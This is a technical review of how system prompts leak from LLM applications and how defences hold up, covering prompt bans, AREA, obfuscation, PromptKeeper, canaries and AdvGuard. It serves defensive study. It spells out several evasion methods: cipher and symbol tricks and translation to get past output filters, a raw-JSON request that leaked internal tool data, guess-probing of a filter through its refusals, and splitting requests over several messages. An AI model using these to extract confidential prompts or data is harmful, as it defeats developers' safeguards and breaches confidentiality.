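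The table compares an "instruction defence", which adds a ban to the prompt, with a "sandwich defence", which puts safety instructions both before and after it. Its figures are the lowest and highest success rates across the three attacks and three collections.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% |
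| Gemma-2 (9B) | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% |

A ban stopped almost all attacks on the two OpenAI models but did little on Gemma-2, where even the sandwich often failed. Das and colleagues cite a version of Gemma-2 that Google tuned for drug research, which may have made it worse at following general instructions. The sandwich clearly helped Falcon-3, where it cut the share of successful attacks on one collection of short prompts from 78.7% with the plain instruction to less than 1%.

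In the instruction results, the success rate for each model and collection is exactly the same for all three attacks, even where it is 6.96% of 1,250 prompts. Where the rates aren't zero, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may repeat one measurement three times. The sandwich results don't have this problem.

Some of the prompt could also have leaked despite a 0% success rate, because a loose paraphrase or half of the prompt could fall short of Das and colleagues' similarity threshold of 0.9. None of the scores in the JustAsk test would reach 0.9, even with no defence. The attackers also never changed a query after a refusal. The safest conclusion is that a ban can stop a capable model from copying out its prompt when someone makes one of a few known requests.

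Li and colleagues also tested a plain instruction against six extraction methods, including their own ExtraHerO. The table shows the percentage of the prompt's key terms that each method recovered and the sentence-level similarity out of 100. RTS prompts the model to continue from the presumed opening of its prompt. PRSA and T-GPS reconstruct the prompt from the model's description of itself.

| Attack | Key terms, no defence | Key terms, with ban | Similarity, no defence | Similarity, with ban |
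|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 13.44 | 2.67 | 54.08 | 49.42 |
| RTS | 24.92 | 14.81 | 62.54 | 47.41 |
| output2prompt | 1.11 | 1.79 | 42.40 | 43.18 |
| PRSA | 5.36 | 7.42 | 58.38 | 61.00 |
| T-GPS | 19.80 | 12.79 | 63.66 | 63.66 |
| ExtraHerO | 49.90 | 14.60 | 81.41 | 72.64 |

(ExtraHerO's undefended score is higher here than the 30.89% in the main experiment, so Li and colleagues probably used a different selection of prompts.)

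With the ban, ExtraHerO recovered about 71% fewer key terms, a much larger effect than Zheng and colleagues found. Output2prompt and PRSA did slightly better with the ban, and T-GPS kept the same similarity but recovered about a third fewer key terms, so Li and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that all the attacks "largely degrade". These three attacks work from answers that ordinary questions could produce. A ban on revealing instructions doesn't cover such questions, so it mainly hinders attackers who ask for the prompt.

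Li and colleagues expected the instruction to work well, since none of these attacks was designed to get past a defence. Their rules also favoured the defender. If the service recognised an extraction attempt and refused, the attack ended and counted as a failure, whereas a persistent attacker would keep going. That difference may explain much of the gap between the two studies, because JustAsk tries another strategy when one fails. A ban seems worth adding, since it takes only one sentence and defeats much casual copying, but the evidence for it comes mainly from attackers who gave up early.

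A protective instruction can also leak with the rest of the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tested system prompts as a defense against jailbreaks that contain very many examples. Placing the system prompt after the attack text gave the best protection, but the models often repeated the system prompt before answering. The paper recommends that developers who need secrecy consider changing the model's internal computations instead of adding text.

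### Attention drift

Why would a model with a clear ban in front of it reveal the prompt anyway? Yang and colleagues looked for an answer in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. For every new token, the model assigns a weight to each token already in the sequence. The researchers compared the average weight on the words of the ban, A_def, with the average weight on the words of the attacker's query, A_adv:

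defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A ratio of 0.5 means the average word of the ban and the average word of the query receive equal weight. Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 200 extraction queries and 100 differently worded bans for a total of 200,000 test cases on each of three small open models. GPT-4.1 sorted the outcomes into explicit leaks and clear refusals. The ratio tended to be lower in leaks than in refusals. The researchers call this "attention drift" and describe it as a gradual shift away from the ban, but the imbalance was already visible when the model generated the first token of its answer.

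They then traced the calculation to find where the imbalance began. An attention weight starts as a score that measures how well an earlier token matches what the model is about to produce. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before scoring, the ban and the query looked about equally strong. The scores slightly favoured the query, presumably because the model was preparing to answer it, and softmax enlarged the difference.

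Most of the scores were negative and contributed little after softmax, so Yang and colleagues approximate the outcome from the non-negative ones:

(attention on query) / (attention on ban) ≈ (|A|ρ_A / |D|ρ_D) × e^(μ_A − μ_D)

Here |A| and |D| are the numbers of tokens in the query and the ban, ρ_A and ρ_D are the shares of those tokens with non-negative scores, and μ_A and μ_D are the averages of those scores. In successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, about 3.6% of the query's tokens and 3.3% of the ban's had non-negative scores, which averaged 0.727 and 0.631 respectively. If the two texts were equally long, the query would receive about 1.08 × 1.10 ≈ 1.2 times as much attention as the ban. The same illustrative calculation gives about 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

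That is a modest advantage, and it doesn't match the paper's most striking example, in which the ban receives almost no attention. A few query tokens with very high scores could explain the difference, because softmax gives them disproportionate weight and averaging hides them. Still, the formula alone better explains a moderate shift of attention towards the query than a near-total loss of attention to the ban.

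Low attention to the ban could be a result of the model's compliance with the attacker rather than its cause. A model that is about to refuse has to produce the refusal described in the ban, so it would naturally attend to the ban's words. To test this, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the leaks stop.

### How AREA redirects attention

Yang and colleagues' defence, AREA (for "attention re-anchoring"), attempts this with a soft prompt. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of embeddings trained directly, so they need not correspond to any real word. AREA inserts eight of these between the ban and the user's query, and leaves the system prompt, the ban and the model's weights unchanged.

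Training adjusts the eight embeddings to serve three aims at once:

- The first token of an answer should put more attention on the ban than on the user's query. The penalty is −log(A_def / A_usr), where A_usr is the average attention on the query, and training applies it only to harmless queries so that the effect doesn't depend on the wording of known attacks.
- When the query is an extraction attempt, the model should output the exact refusal phrase that the ban specifies.
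- When the query is harmless, the probabilities of the next tokens should stay close to those of the undefended application.

The third aim keeps the other two from ruining the application. When the researchers removed it, the model's answers became incoherent. Training used 200 general-knowledge questions and only 20 extraction queries, and took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor.

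Removing the attention term weakened the defence, and models sometimes began with a refusal and then carried out the attacker's request. Removing the term that trains refusals weakened it even more. Random embeddings in the same position gave almost no protection. The attention term helps, but AREA also trains the model directly to refuse, so its overall success can't confirm that attention drift is the main cause of leaks.

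Training AREA requires the model's weights, and running it requires the ability to insert embeddings where text would normally go. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the defender is the platform. A developer who accesses GPT or Claude through an API could not use AREA in this form.

### Replacing the readable text

AREA leaves the system prompt in the model's input, so a sufficiently good query might still extract it. Three other methods remove it from the input, so an attacker can't get the original words however many times they try. No ban can offer that protection, but these methods make it difficult to preserve the application's behaviour.

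Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, start from a random prompt and adjust it until the model answers as it would with the original. Let s be the original prompt, s_obf the replacement and U a set of sample queries. The method looks for the replacement that minimises

Σ ℓ(s, s_obf, u), summed over all u in U

where ℓ measures how much the two prompts' outputs differ. It is the sum of cross-entropy, which rewards the same choice of words, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rewards similar probabilities for all the possible words.

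The replacement prompt can be "hard" or "soft". A hard prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens that looks like nonsense. Tokens can't change gradually, so an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient swaps them one at a time, using the model's gradients to find promising substitutions. The defender needs the model's weights for this search, but can then use the result anywhere a text prompt would go. A soft prompt consists of embeddings, which training can adjust in tiny steps. Pape and colleagues concentrate on soft prompts because they reproduce behaviour more precisely and don't translate directly into text. But the defender needs access to the embedding layer whenever the application runs.

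Pape and colleagues compared the obfuscated and original prompts on eight measures of the model's output and found them consistently comparable. They also tried three attacks to reverse the obfuscation. One with ordinary query access generally failed, as did one of two with full access to the model and the obfuscated prompt. The other full-access attack recovered individual words but no meaningful text. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the obfuscated prompt contains no meaningful information. The formula above does not penalise a replacement for resembling the original, so they rely on the random starting point and on their tests.

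*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) also trains a substitute in embedding space, but aims more explicitly to make the prompt an attacker extracts useless for reproducing the original task, while preserving that task for the model. Zheng and colleagues say they couldn't test it on commercial models because it needs the model's weights, gradients and a way to supply custom embeddings. It trains for 50 passes over representative queries. Zhuang and colleagues report that it protected 250 of 264 combinations of model and system prompt (94.70%), while the next-best defence protected 113 (42.80%).

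SysVec, described in *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), encodes the system prompt as vectors and adds them to the model's internal representations, in layers between the input and the output. The input therefore contains no system prompt. Like the other two methods, SysVec learns from examples of how the model behaves with the original prompt, but the defender must also be able to change the model's internal activity while it runs. Cao and colleagues report that the vectors mitigated leaks and improved the model's general ability to follow instructions. The vectors also reduced the model's tendency, common in long conversations, to drift from its original instructions.

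### Leakage and usability in LeakBench

These studies used different models, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, LeakBench, runs the same tests on seven defences. It has 50 real-world system prompts, 200 extraction queries for each of three small models, and about 5,000 harmless queries that fit the prompts' tasks.

Four of the seven defences add text to the prompt. Random insertion surrounds it with irrelevant tokens, and a repeated prefix puts a long meaningless sequence before it. A fake prompt gives the attacker a false instruction that is easy to extract, while "only local lookup" tells the model not to refer to long passages of text. The other three are prompt obfuscation, SysVec and an output filter from *PromptKeeper* (2024), which replaces answers that statistically resemble leaks. The seven do not include ProxyPrompt. Yang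 and colleagues later used the same benchmark to test AREA and a plain ban.

GPT-4.1 rated leakage, usefulness and consistency from 1 to 10. Usefulness means how well answers to harmless queries follow the original prompt, and consistency means how closely they match the undefended application's answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Semantic similarity (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
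|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 0.72 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 0.61 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 0.72 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only local lookup | 7.09 | 0.75 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| Output filter | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| Plain ban | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

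Adding text left the application usable but did little to stop the attacks. Obfuscation and SysVec reduced leakage to almost the lowest possible score, but they also made the application less useful. AREA's leakage scores were close to theirs, and it was rated almost as usable as the defences that add text. On the other two models, its leakage ratings were also low (1.57 and 2.06), but semantic similarity was around 0.4. The researchers read those answers and found that the models had refused and then explained why, in language that resembled the prompt.

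The main comparison doesn't include scores for an undefended application, so it is unclear how much the weaker defences helped. Elsewhere in the paper, undefended Llama-3.1-8B received leakage ratings between 6.09 and 8.02 against other attacks. The plain ban, rated 6.14, may therefore have reduced leakage only a little, and "only local lookup", rated 7.09, may not have reduced it at all. Without undefended scores, the highest achievable consistency score is also unknown. Even an undefended application would probably score below 10 against its own earlier answers, because answers vary between runs.

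The poor usability of SysVec and prompt obfuscation conflicts with what their inventors reported. Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training examples. A replacement prompt captures only the behaviour that its sample queries bring out, and a real system prompt may contain rules that few queries trigger. Suppose someone trains a replacement for the hotel chatbot's prompt on questions about rooms and breakfast. None of the original answers would mention a discount, so nothing in the training would lead the replacement to encode the 15 percent limit. In LeakBench, the sample queries for prompt obfuscation came from TruthfulQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Pape and colleagues had used the same setting in their case study, but better-chosen queries might have preserved more of each application's behaviour.

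Yang and colleagues also offer a counting argument for why it is harder to replace a prompt than to add to it. Suppose that a soft prompt consists of k embeddings of d numbers each, and that training can distinguish m different values of each number. There are then mᵏᵈ distinguishable soft prompts. If the defender wants a separate replacement for every prompt in a set S whose members all produce different behaviour, then

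kd ≥ log|S| / log m

The argument is correct, but it probably doesn't explain the loss of usability. For example, even if each number in an embedding had only two distinguishable values, eight embeddings of 4,096 numbers would allow 2³²⁷⁶⁸ soft prompts, far more than the roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. The soft prompt has plenty of room for the information, so the choice of training examples seems the likelier problem.

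A smaller test with complete applications supports this. Yang and colleagues built three agents on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One played a character, another followed a long set of game rules, and the third searched an outside document collection. Obfuscation preserved the character but substantially damaged the rule-following agent, and it didn't reliably preserve the third agent's searches. AREA kept all three working about as well as they had without a defence. The agent-building software accepted only text, so the researchers converted both methods' trained embeddings into tokens. They left out SysVec because the software didn't allow changes to the model's internal layers.

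LeakBench's queries are fixed, so Yang and colleagues also attacked AREA with a language model that revised its queries based on the answers. It wrote five new queries per round for up to 100 rounds. When another model judged the visible answers and chose which queries to develop further, leakage rose only mildly. But when the researchers used the true prompt to pick the best of the same answers, semantic similarity rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, or 450 queries. Most of the leaked material was paraphrase. Real attackers don't have the prompt, so they can't select answers this way. But the answers they receive may already contain much of the information, as they did here, and the attackers would still have to recognise it. They may be able to recognise some of it by comparing many answers for agreement, as JustAsk does.

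Giving less weight to usability in training made AREA more resistant to this attack. The developer can therefore give up some quality for more secrecy, but has to guess in advance how long an attacker will persist.

### What the behaviour still reveals

Prompt obfuscation replaces the prompt's text and, by its own formula, succeeds to the extent that the model gives the same answers as before. Output2prompt and similar methods need only ordinary answers to reconstruct a prompt. A perfect replacement would therefore leave them with the same information as before, and an imperfect one would protect the application mainly by making it worse.

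LeakBench's attack queries try to make the model disclose its prompt, and none infers the prompt from normal use. The low scores for obfuscation and SysVec show that these methods hide the prompt's wording and make the model much less likely to describe its instructions in response to such queries. Those scores don't establish that a competitor would find the application harder to imitate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores don't measure how useful the leaked material would be to an attacker.

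Another weakness of hard prompt obfuscation is that a model might repeat the nonsense text. The text was optimised to reproduce the application's behaviour on a particular model, so a thief with access to the same model could paste it in and get a working copy, even if, as Pape and colleagues argue, the thief could not interpret it or adapt it to another purpose. Soft prompts and SysVec avoid this problem because a chatbot can't output its embeddings or internal vectors as a usable prompt.

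Replacing the text helps someone who sells carefully written prompts, but it doesn't help a company hide a rule like the hotel's discount limit, because ordinary use reveals it. Rules that almost never affect an answer are the easiest to hide from an attacker who studies the model's behaviour, but a replacement is also most likely to lose them, because the training queries rarely trigger them. None of these methods works well for access keys. If the model must reproduce a key to call a tool, a copy with one wrong character won't work, and the model can still output an accurate copy to an attacker. A key is safer in the software around the model, where no question to the chatbot can reach it.

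## Can a leak be caught in the model's answer?

An output filter checks each answer after the model generates it, and blocks or replaces any answer that appears to contain the system prompt. Prompt hardening depends on the model following its instructions, whereas a filter is separate software that a user can't persuade to make an exception. A filter can also stop a completely new kind of attack, because it only has to detect the prompt in the answer, though this is hard when the answer changes the prompt's wording.

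### Matching runs of words

The simplest filter blocks any answer that shares n consecutive words with the prompt. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a version with n set to 5 that returned an empty answer whenever it found a match.

The hotel chatbot shows how such a filter can both miss a leak and block a helpful answer. The chatbot's paraphrased answer about room reservations never repeats more than three words of the prompt in a row, so the filter lets it through. But if a guest asks for 20 percent off, the chatbot might reply, "I can't offer a discount above 15 percent." This helpful answer repeats six consecutive words of the rule "Never offer a discount above 15 percent", so the guest sees a blank. Setting n to 7 would let the answer through, but it would also let through more partial copies of the prompt.

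Zhang and colleagues tested the filter against their original queries, which relied on the model copying out its prompt. The filter cut the queries' success rate to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna. They then asked the model to alter its answer in a way they could reverse, either by putting a symbol between every two words or by encrypting the text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table shows the share of prompts they recovered, averaged over three collections.

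| Model | Original attack, no filter | Altered answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The filter protected the weakest model almost completely, because that model couldn't follow the formatting instructions, and failed most often on the largest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no filter is likely to prevent extraction as models become more capable. Three models from three families are weak evidence for a general rule, and without a filter, capability and leakage were only weakly correlated (0.28 across the eleven models). But the explanation is convincing, since a model that can transform text in more ways gives the attacker more ways past the filter. None of the three models could use the cipher reliably, so nearly all the successful attacks relied on inserting symbols. Models have since become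 much better at such transformations.

A developer could strip out symbols before comparing the texts, but would still have to anticipate every other transformation, including translation. Zhang and colleagues found that a request to Bing Chat failed in English, probably because of an output filter, but the same request in Japanese produced the prompt.

Later attacks often didn't need any such trick. JustAsk mostly obtained paraphrases of the instructions, so a word-overlap filter would have had little to match.

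### Comparing meaning

A filter can compare meanings instead of words. *PromptKeeper* tests one that measures the semantic similarity between the answer and the prompt, and generates a new answer if the score is too high. This filter worked much better than a ban or a check on incoming queries. But its embedding model, trained mainly on English text, scored translations poorly, so an English prompt could leak in French.

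A multilingual embedding model would probably close that gap, but it would still have trouble telling a leak from an answer on the same subject. Almost everything a hotel chatbot says resembles its prompt to some extent, so a threshold low enough to catch every paraphrase would also flag many ordinary answers.

### How PromptKeeper tests for a leak

PromptKeeper's own filter examines how predictable the answer was to the model. It uses a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a default assumption until the evidence against it is strong enough. The default here is that the answer r reveals something about the system prompt p, so the filter lets an answer through only if it looks sufficiently like one that reveals nothing. The test compares two probabilities:

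Λ = f_leak(r) / f_zero(r)

Here f_leak(r) is the probability of the answer if there is a leak, and f_zero(r) is its probability if there isn't. The filter accepts the answer when Λ is below a threshold c, chosen so that only a share α of leaking answers would get through (0.05 in the main experiments). The paper calls α a false positive rate, but α does not measure how many harmless answers the filter wrongly flags. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no other test with the same α lets through more of the safe answers.

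Nobody can work out these probabilities for every possible answer, so PromptKeeper reduces each answer to one number, the average log-probability of its n tokens:

M = (1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where q is the user's query. The closer M is to zero, the more predictable the wording was. A model that is copying text already in its input can usually predict each next word with high confidence, so one would expect a recited prompt to score higher than a freely written answer.

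Before the application goes live, the developer collects two sets of answers from the model. For the first, the model answers unrelated questions without the system prompt. For the second, it has the system prompt and responds to requests to repeat its instructions in various languages. The developer then fits a bell curve to each set's M scores. When a new answer arrives, the filter estimates Λ by dividing the height of one curve at that answer's M score by the height of the other.

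In an invented example, leaking answers have an average M of −0.2 (a typical token probability of 82%) and safe answers have an average of −0.5 (61%). Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 0.05, the filter accepts answers that score below about −0.36 and replaces the rest, including about 9% of the safe ones. If the developer allows only 1% of leaks through, the cutoff moves to about −0.43 and the filter replaces 25% of the safe answers.

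The 5% figure calls for caution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to the true probabilities, but the filter uses two bell curves fitted to one summary score. The example leaks were recitations of the prompt, so the filter may miss far more than 5% of loose paraphrases. Averaging can also hide a short leak. If one clause of a 200-word answer reveals the hotel's discount limit, the other words largely determine the score.

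Even with a true miss rate of 5%, a persistent attacker could succeed. If each leaking answer had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one after 14 such answers, and a 95% chance after 59.

### What a refusal gives away

Most safety filters replace a blocked answer with a refusal. That works for withholding harmful content, but when a filter is protecting a secret, the refusal itself can give away information about it.

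*PromptKeeper* gives the example of an assistant that drafts emails of up to 100 words and keeps that limit secret. If a user asks for the limit, the filter blocks the answer. The attacker instead has the model repeat a sentence containing a guess at the limit. A wrong guess comes back unchanged, but a guess close to 100 looks like a leak and triggers the filter. The attacker can try a range of guesses and see which one is blocked. When the researchers modified PromptKeeper to return nothing after detecting a leak, this attack worked at every value of α they tried.

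Such a search can be quick. Suppose the filter reacts to any guess within 5 of the true limit, and the attacker knows that the limit is between 20 and 200. Guessing in steps of ten would take at most 19 queries to get within 5 of it. The empty answers in the 2023 experiment have the same weakness. Anyone who could get the model to repeat a chosen five-word phrase could find out whether the prompt contained it.

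PromptKeeper therefore discards the suspicious answer and has the model answer the same query again with a dummy prompt. The dummy is about as long as the real prompt and in the same language, but contains only general instructions. To create it, the researchers asked the model to draft a system prompt for a general chatbot, then adjusted the length by hand. Unlike a decoy prompt, it isn't meant to convince an attacker that it is real. In the email example, the model with the dummy prompt repeated the sentence whether or not the guess was right.

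This hides the detection from the attacker only if the new answer looks like one the application would normally give. If the hotel chatbot usually answers as a cheerful concierge but suddenly sounds like a general assistant, the attacker may notice the switch. The dummy prompt can't imitate the concierge without containing some of the information it is supposed to protect.

### PromptKeeper's results and costs

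The researchers tested PromptKeeper on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three collections of prompts. Their 16 hostile queries asked the model to repeat, spell-check, summarise or translate its instructions. For ordinary queries, they used output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from answers to harmless questions.

They also ran both attacks on models with no system prompt, which provides the baseline that Zheng and colleagues' test of bans lacked. The table shows semantic similarity to the true prompt, out of 100, for Llama and 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. The percentages, calculated from the published scores, show how much of the similarity above the baseline each defence removed.

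| Defence | Hostile queries | Excess removed | Ordinary queries | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | – | 90.9 | – |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 89.3 | 10% | 90.9 | 0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 90.0 | 6% | 89.0 | 24% |
| Semantic similarity filter | 78.7 | 69% | 89.1 | 23% |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 100% | 85.0 | 75% |
| No system prompt (baseline) | 73.2 | – | 83.0 | – |

Against hostile queries, PromptKeeper lowered the BLEU score from 31.0 to 1.2, close to the baseline of 0.3 for a model with no prompt to steal. These scores are averages over all 16 queries, but a persistent attacker needs only the most revealing answer. Scores varied widely around the 1.2 average, so a few answers probably leaked much more than the rest.

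Ordinary queries were harder to defend against. On Mistral, PromptKeeper removed only about 59% of the excess similarity. Output2prompt combines 64 answers, but the filter checks each one separately, so it doesn't measure how much they reveal together. Blocking this attack also means replacing answers to reasonable questions, such as what the application is for. A guest who asks the hotel chatbot what it can do might then get a general assistant's answer. *PromptKeeper* reports a good balance between secrecy and following the prompt, based on ratings by GPT-4, but in LeakBench the filter scored much lower for usefulness than a plain ban.

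The filter should add little computation, although the researchers didn't report any timings. The model already calculates the probabilities of its tokens, so the check needs only a little arithmetic, and only flagged answers need a second generation. If the filter flagged 9% of harmless answers, as in the invented example, 9% of ordinary requests would need two generations.

A bigger obstacle is that PromptKeeper needs detailed token probabilities that many commercial APIs don't provide, so it mainly suits companies that run their own models. Each prompt also needs its own pair of curves. That is manageable for a fixed prompt, but an application that adds different documents to its instructions for every query would need a new pair each time.

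When an application displays an answer word by word, PromptKeeper can check the text as it grows and switch to the dummy prompt partway through, but it can't take back words the user has already seen.

### A leak through a change of format

An application can keep its system prompt secret and still disclose other internal data. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab attacked a client's support assistant, with the client's permission, when it was not yet in public use. The assistant ran on LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools, documents and other agents.

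The team made more than two hundred attempts. In the first 129, they asked the assistant about itself in many ways. They mixed such questions with legitimate ones, disguised them, adopted roles and supplied fake technical records. The assistant refused or revealed nothing every time. The team then stopped asking about the assistant and instead told it how to format its answers. The first such attempt also failed, but the next, attempt 131, produced a leak.

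The format was raw JSON, which programs use to exchange structured data. When an assistant looks up a customer's claim, the tool returns a structured record, and the model normally turns it into a sentence or two. When the team asked for raw JSON, the model passed on the record itself. By repeating the technique, the team obtained the names of the assistant's agents, its tool calls, its safety classifier's output and internal procedures for support staff, but never its system prompt.

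To protect confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica, an imaginary health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1 mini. The replica is simpler than the real system, and Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used, so the demonstration shows how the leak works but not how often the attack would succeed on other systems.

In the 2023 experiment, attackers got the prompt past a filter by changing the format. At Quarkslab, a change of format also got internal data out of a model that had been refusing to disclose it. Both attacks changed the kind of request, as JustAsk does.

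El Yadini concludes that "filtering the output is the only fix that holds", because a rule in the system prompt governs how the model treats the question and doesn't check the answer. A filter makes sense for this leak because a support chat has no reason to show customers raw tool records, and software can recognise their structure far more easily than it can recognise a paraphrased instruction. In the replica, the server passed the model's output to the user unchanged, so even a simple check for such records would have helped.

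A model can't reveal data that it never receives. The developer could have the tool return only the fields a customer may see, keep staff procedures out of the searchable documents and send the classifier's output to a separate program. These measures would work whatever format the attacker requested, while a filter that looked for JSON would miss the same facts written as a sentence. They do less to protect the system prompt, because the model needs its instructions to do its job.

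The exercise is also some evidence that the rules in the assistant's prompt work, since professionals attacked the assistant at length without extracting the prompt's text. But the exercise covered only one application, and the team had found a more productive line of attack by attempt 131.

### Planting a string in the prompt

A canary is a unique random string that the developer adds to the system prompt. A program looks for the string in every answer and can block any answer that contains it before the user sees it. This avoids the need to judge how closely an answer resembles the prompt. A string of 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a match is almost certainly a leak. *Canary Tokens for LLMs*, a short online guide, warns of possible false alarms in fields such as cryptography, where random-looking strings are common, and recommends giving the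 canary a distinctive form.

But the canary contains none of the information the attacker wants, so an answer can leak the prompt's contents without it. Suppose the hotel chatbot's prompt ends with "Reference 7f3a91c2". The paraphrased answer about room reservations and a 15 percent limit leaves out that string, so the program finds nothing. An attacker can also avoid detection by asking only about discounts, which reveals the valuable rule without the string, or by asking for an encoded copy of the prompt, in which the program won't recognise the string.

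The guide suggests combining a canary with a check for semantic similarity. That would catch some paraphrases, but it brings back the problem of setting a threshold. On its own, a canary is best at detecting complete, unaltered copies, with fewer false alarms than a word-overlap filter. It misses copies that stop before the canary.

### Planting a credential

A canary can also be a planted credential that looks like the key to a cloud account but gives access to nothing valuable. Anyone who tries to use it triggers an alert. The developer doesn't have to see the answer in which the key leaked, so this can work even when the attacker has disguised the answer to get past a filter.

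The alert can come quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a set of decoy web servers stocked with fake keys for Amazon's cloud service. Over six days, six machines apparently controlled by the same operator stole 53 of the keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the stolen keys to run the cheapest language model on Amazon's service. The keys came from files on web servers, not from system prompts, but the speed suggests that an automated thief that found a key in a prompt might also use it at once.

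Even then, the alert would arrive after the prompt had leaked. It might never arrive, since a competitor who wants to copy the hotel chatbot has no reason to try a cloud key. The alert also requires the key to leak intact, and Zheng and colleagues found planted keys impractical to extract. An attacker could therefore obtain everything of value without triggering the alert.

### Two million planted secrets

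The largest test of this idea looked for a different kind of leak, breaches at AI providers. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos planted canaries in about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how the researchers sent the prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake Amazon keys tied to an empty account. If someone used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from and which service had received that prompt.

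None of these leaks involved a user extracting a prompt from a chatbot. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and sent them to companies that run models for others, and the secrets leaked from those companies. Moore also reports that some providers ignored settings that should have stopped them from storing prompts. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, says the theft went on for months.

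OpenRouter, the service through which Zheng and colleagues reached their 41 models, passes requests on to many such companies. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, which are individual models offered by particular providers. It withdrew some of the labels only as a precaution. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

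The study therefore doesn't estimate how often users extract system prompts or how well canaries would detect extraction. It also doesn't count every leak by a provider, because it would have missed a thief who read a prompt without using the key or opening the address. It does reveal a route that no output filter can block. Developers send their system prompt to the provider with every request, and someone who copies it from the provider's records doesn't need an answer from the model.

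Tracing could also help against extraction by users. If a developer put a different fake key in the prompt for each session, anyone using one of those keys would reveal which conversation leaked the prompt. The developer could then examine that user's earlier queries and block the account, although the user would already have the prompt.

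## Can a persistent attacker be recognised and shut out?

An output filter acts only after the model has produced an answer, and a planted key reveals a leak only after it has happened. A detector that examines the user's queries can act earlier. It can refuse a suspicious query before the model receives it, or close the session once the queries together look like an attack. Closing the session is a persistence-based defence, meaning that repeated attempts trigger it. If it works, attackers lose their main advantage, the freedom to try again.

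Recall is the share of attack queries that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags. A stricter detector usually catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless queries.

### One query or the whole conversation

A single-query classifier estimates how likely a single message is to be an attack. PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from Protect AI, both work this way. Such a classifier needs no record of the conversation and can stop an attacker's first attempt. But an attacker can spread a request over several messages that look harmless on their own. Someone might ask the hotel chatbot which guidelines it follows on discounts, then ask for more precise wording, then ask what else the guidelines cover. Few guests would send all three of these messages, though any guest might send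 one.

A sequence detector keeps a record of earlier queries and judges them together. The simplest version treats a long session as suspicious in itself. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes one for a setting in which attackers try to copy a model's knowledge rather than its prompt. The detector adds up points for long queries, for words such as "define" and "explain", and for the number of queries so far in the session. This takes little compute, but a student working through a textbook would also score highly.

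AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues' defence against prompt extraction, checks for queries that resemble one another and also uses a classifier that judges each query on its own. It sits between the user and the model and needs only the queries and a session identifier, so unlike AREA or PromptKeeper, it works for a developer who uses a model through an API.

### How AdvGuard works

AdvGuard first sends each query to the single-query classifier, a version of the text-classification model DeBERTa trained on known extraction attempts. The classifier gives the query a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.8, AdvGuard can refuse the query immediately.

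For each query that passes, AdvGuard computes an embedding and compares it with those of earlier queries in the session. It links the query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the 80th percentile of the similarities between 10,000 harmless queries and their second-nearest neighbours. On one collection of maths problems, linking each query to its three nearest neighbours instead of one raised the false positive rate from 3.4% to 16.35% and roughly tripled the processing time.

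Linked queries form clusters. The score of a cluster C is the sum of the similarities along its links:

s_C = Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over the linked pairs (i, j) in C

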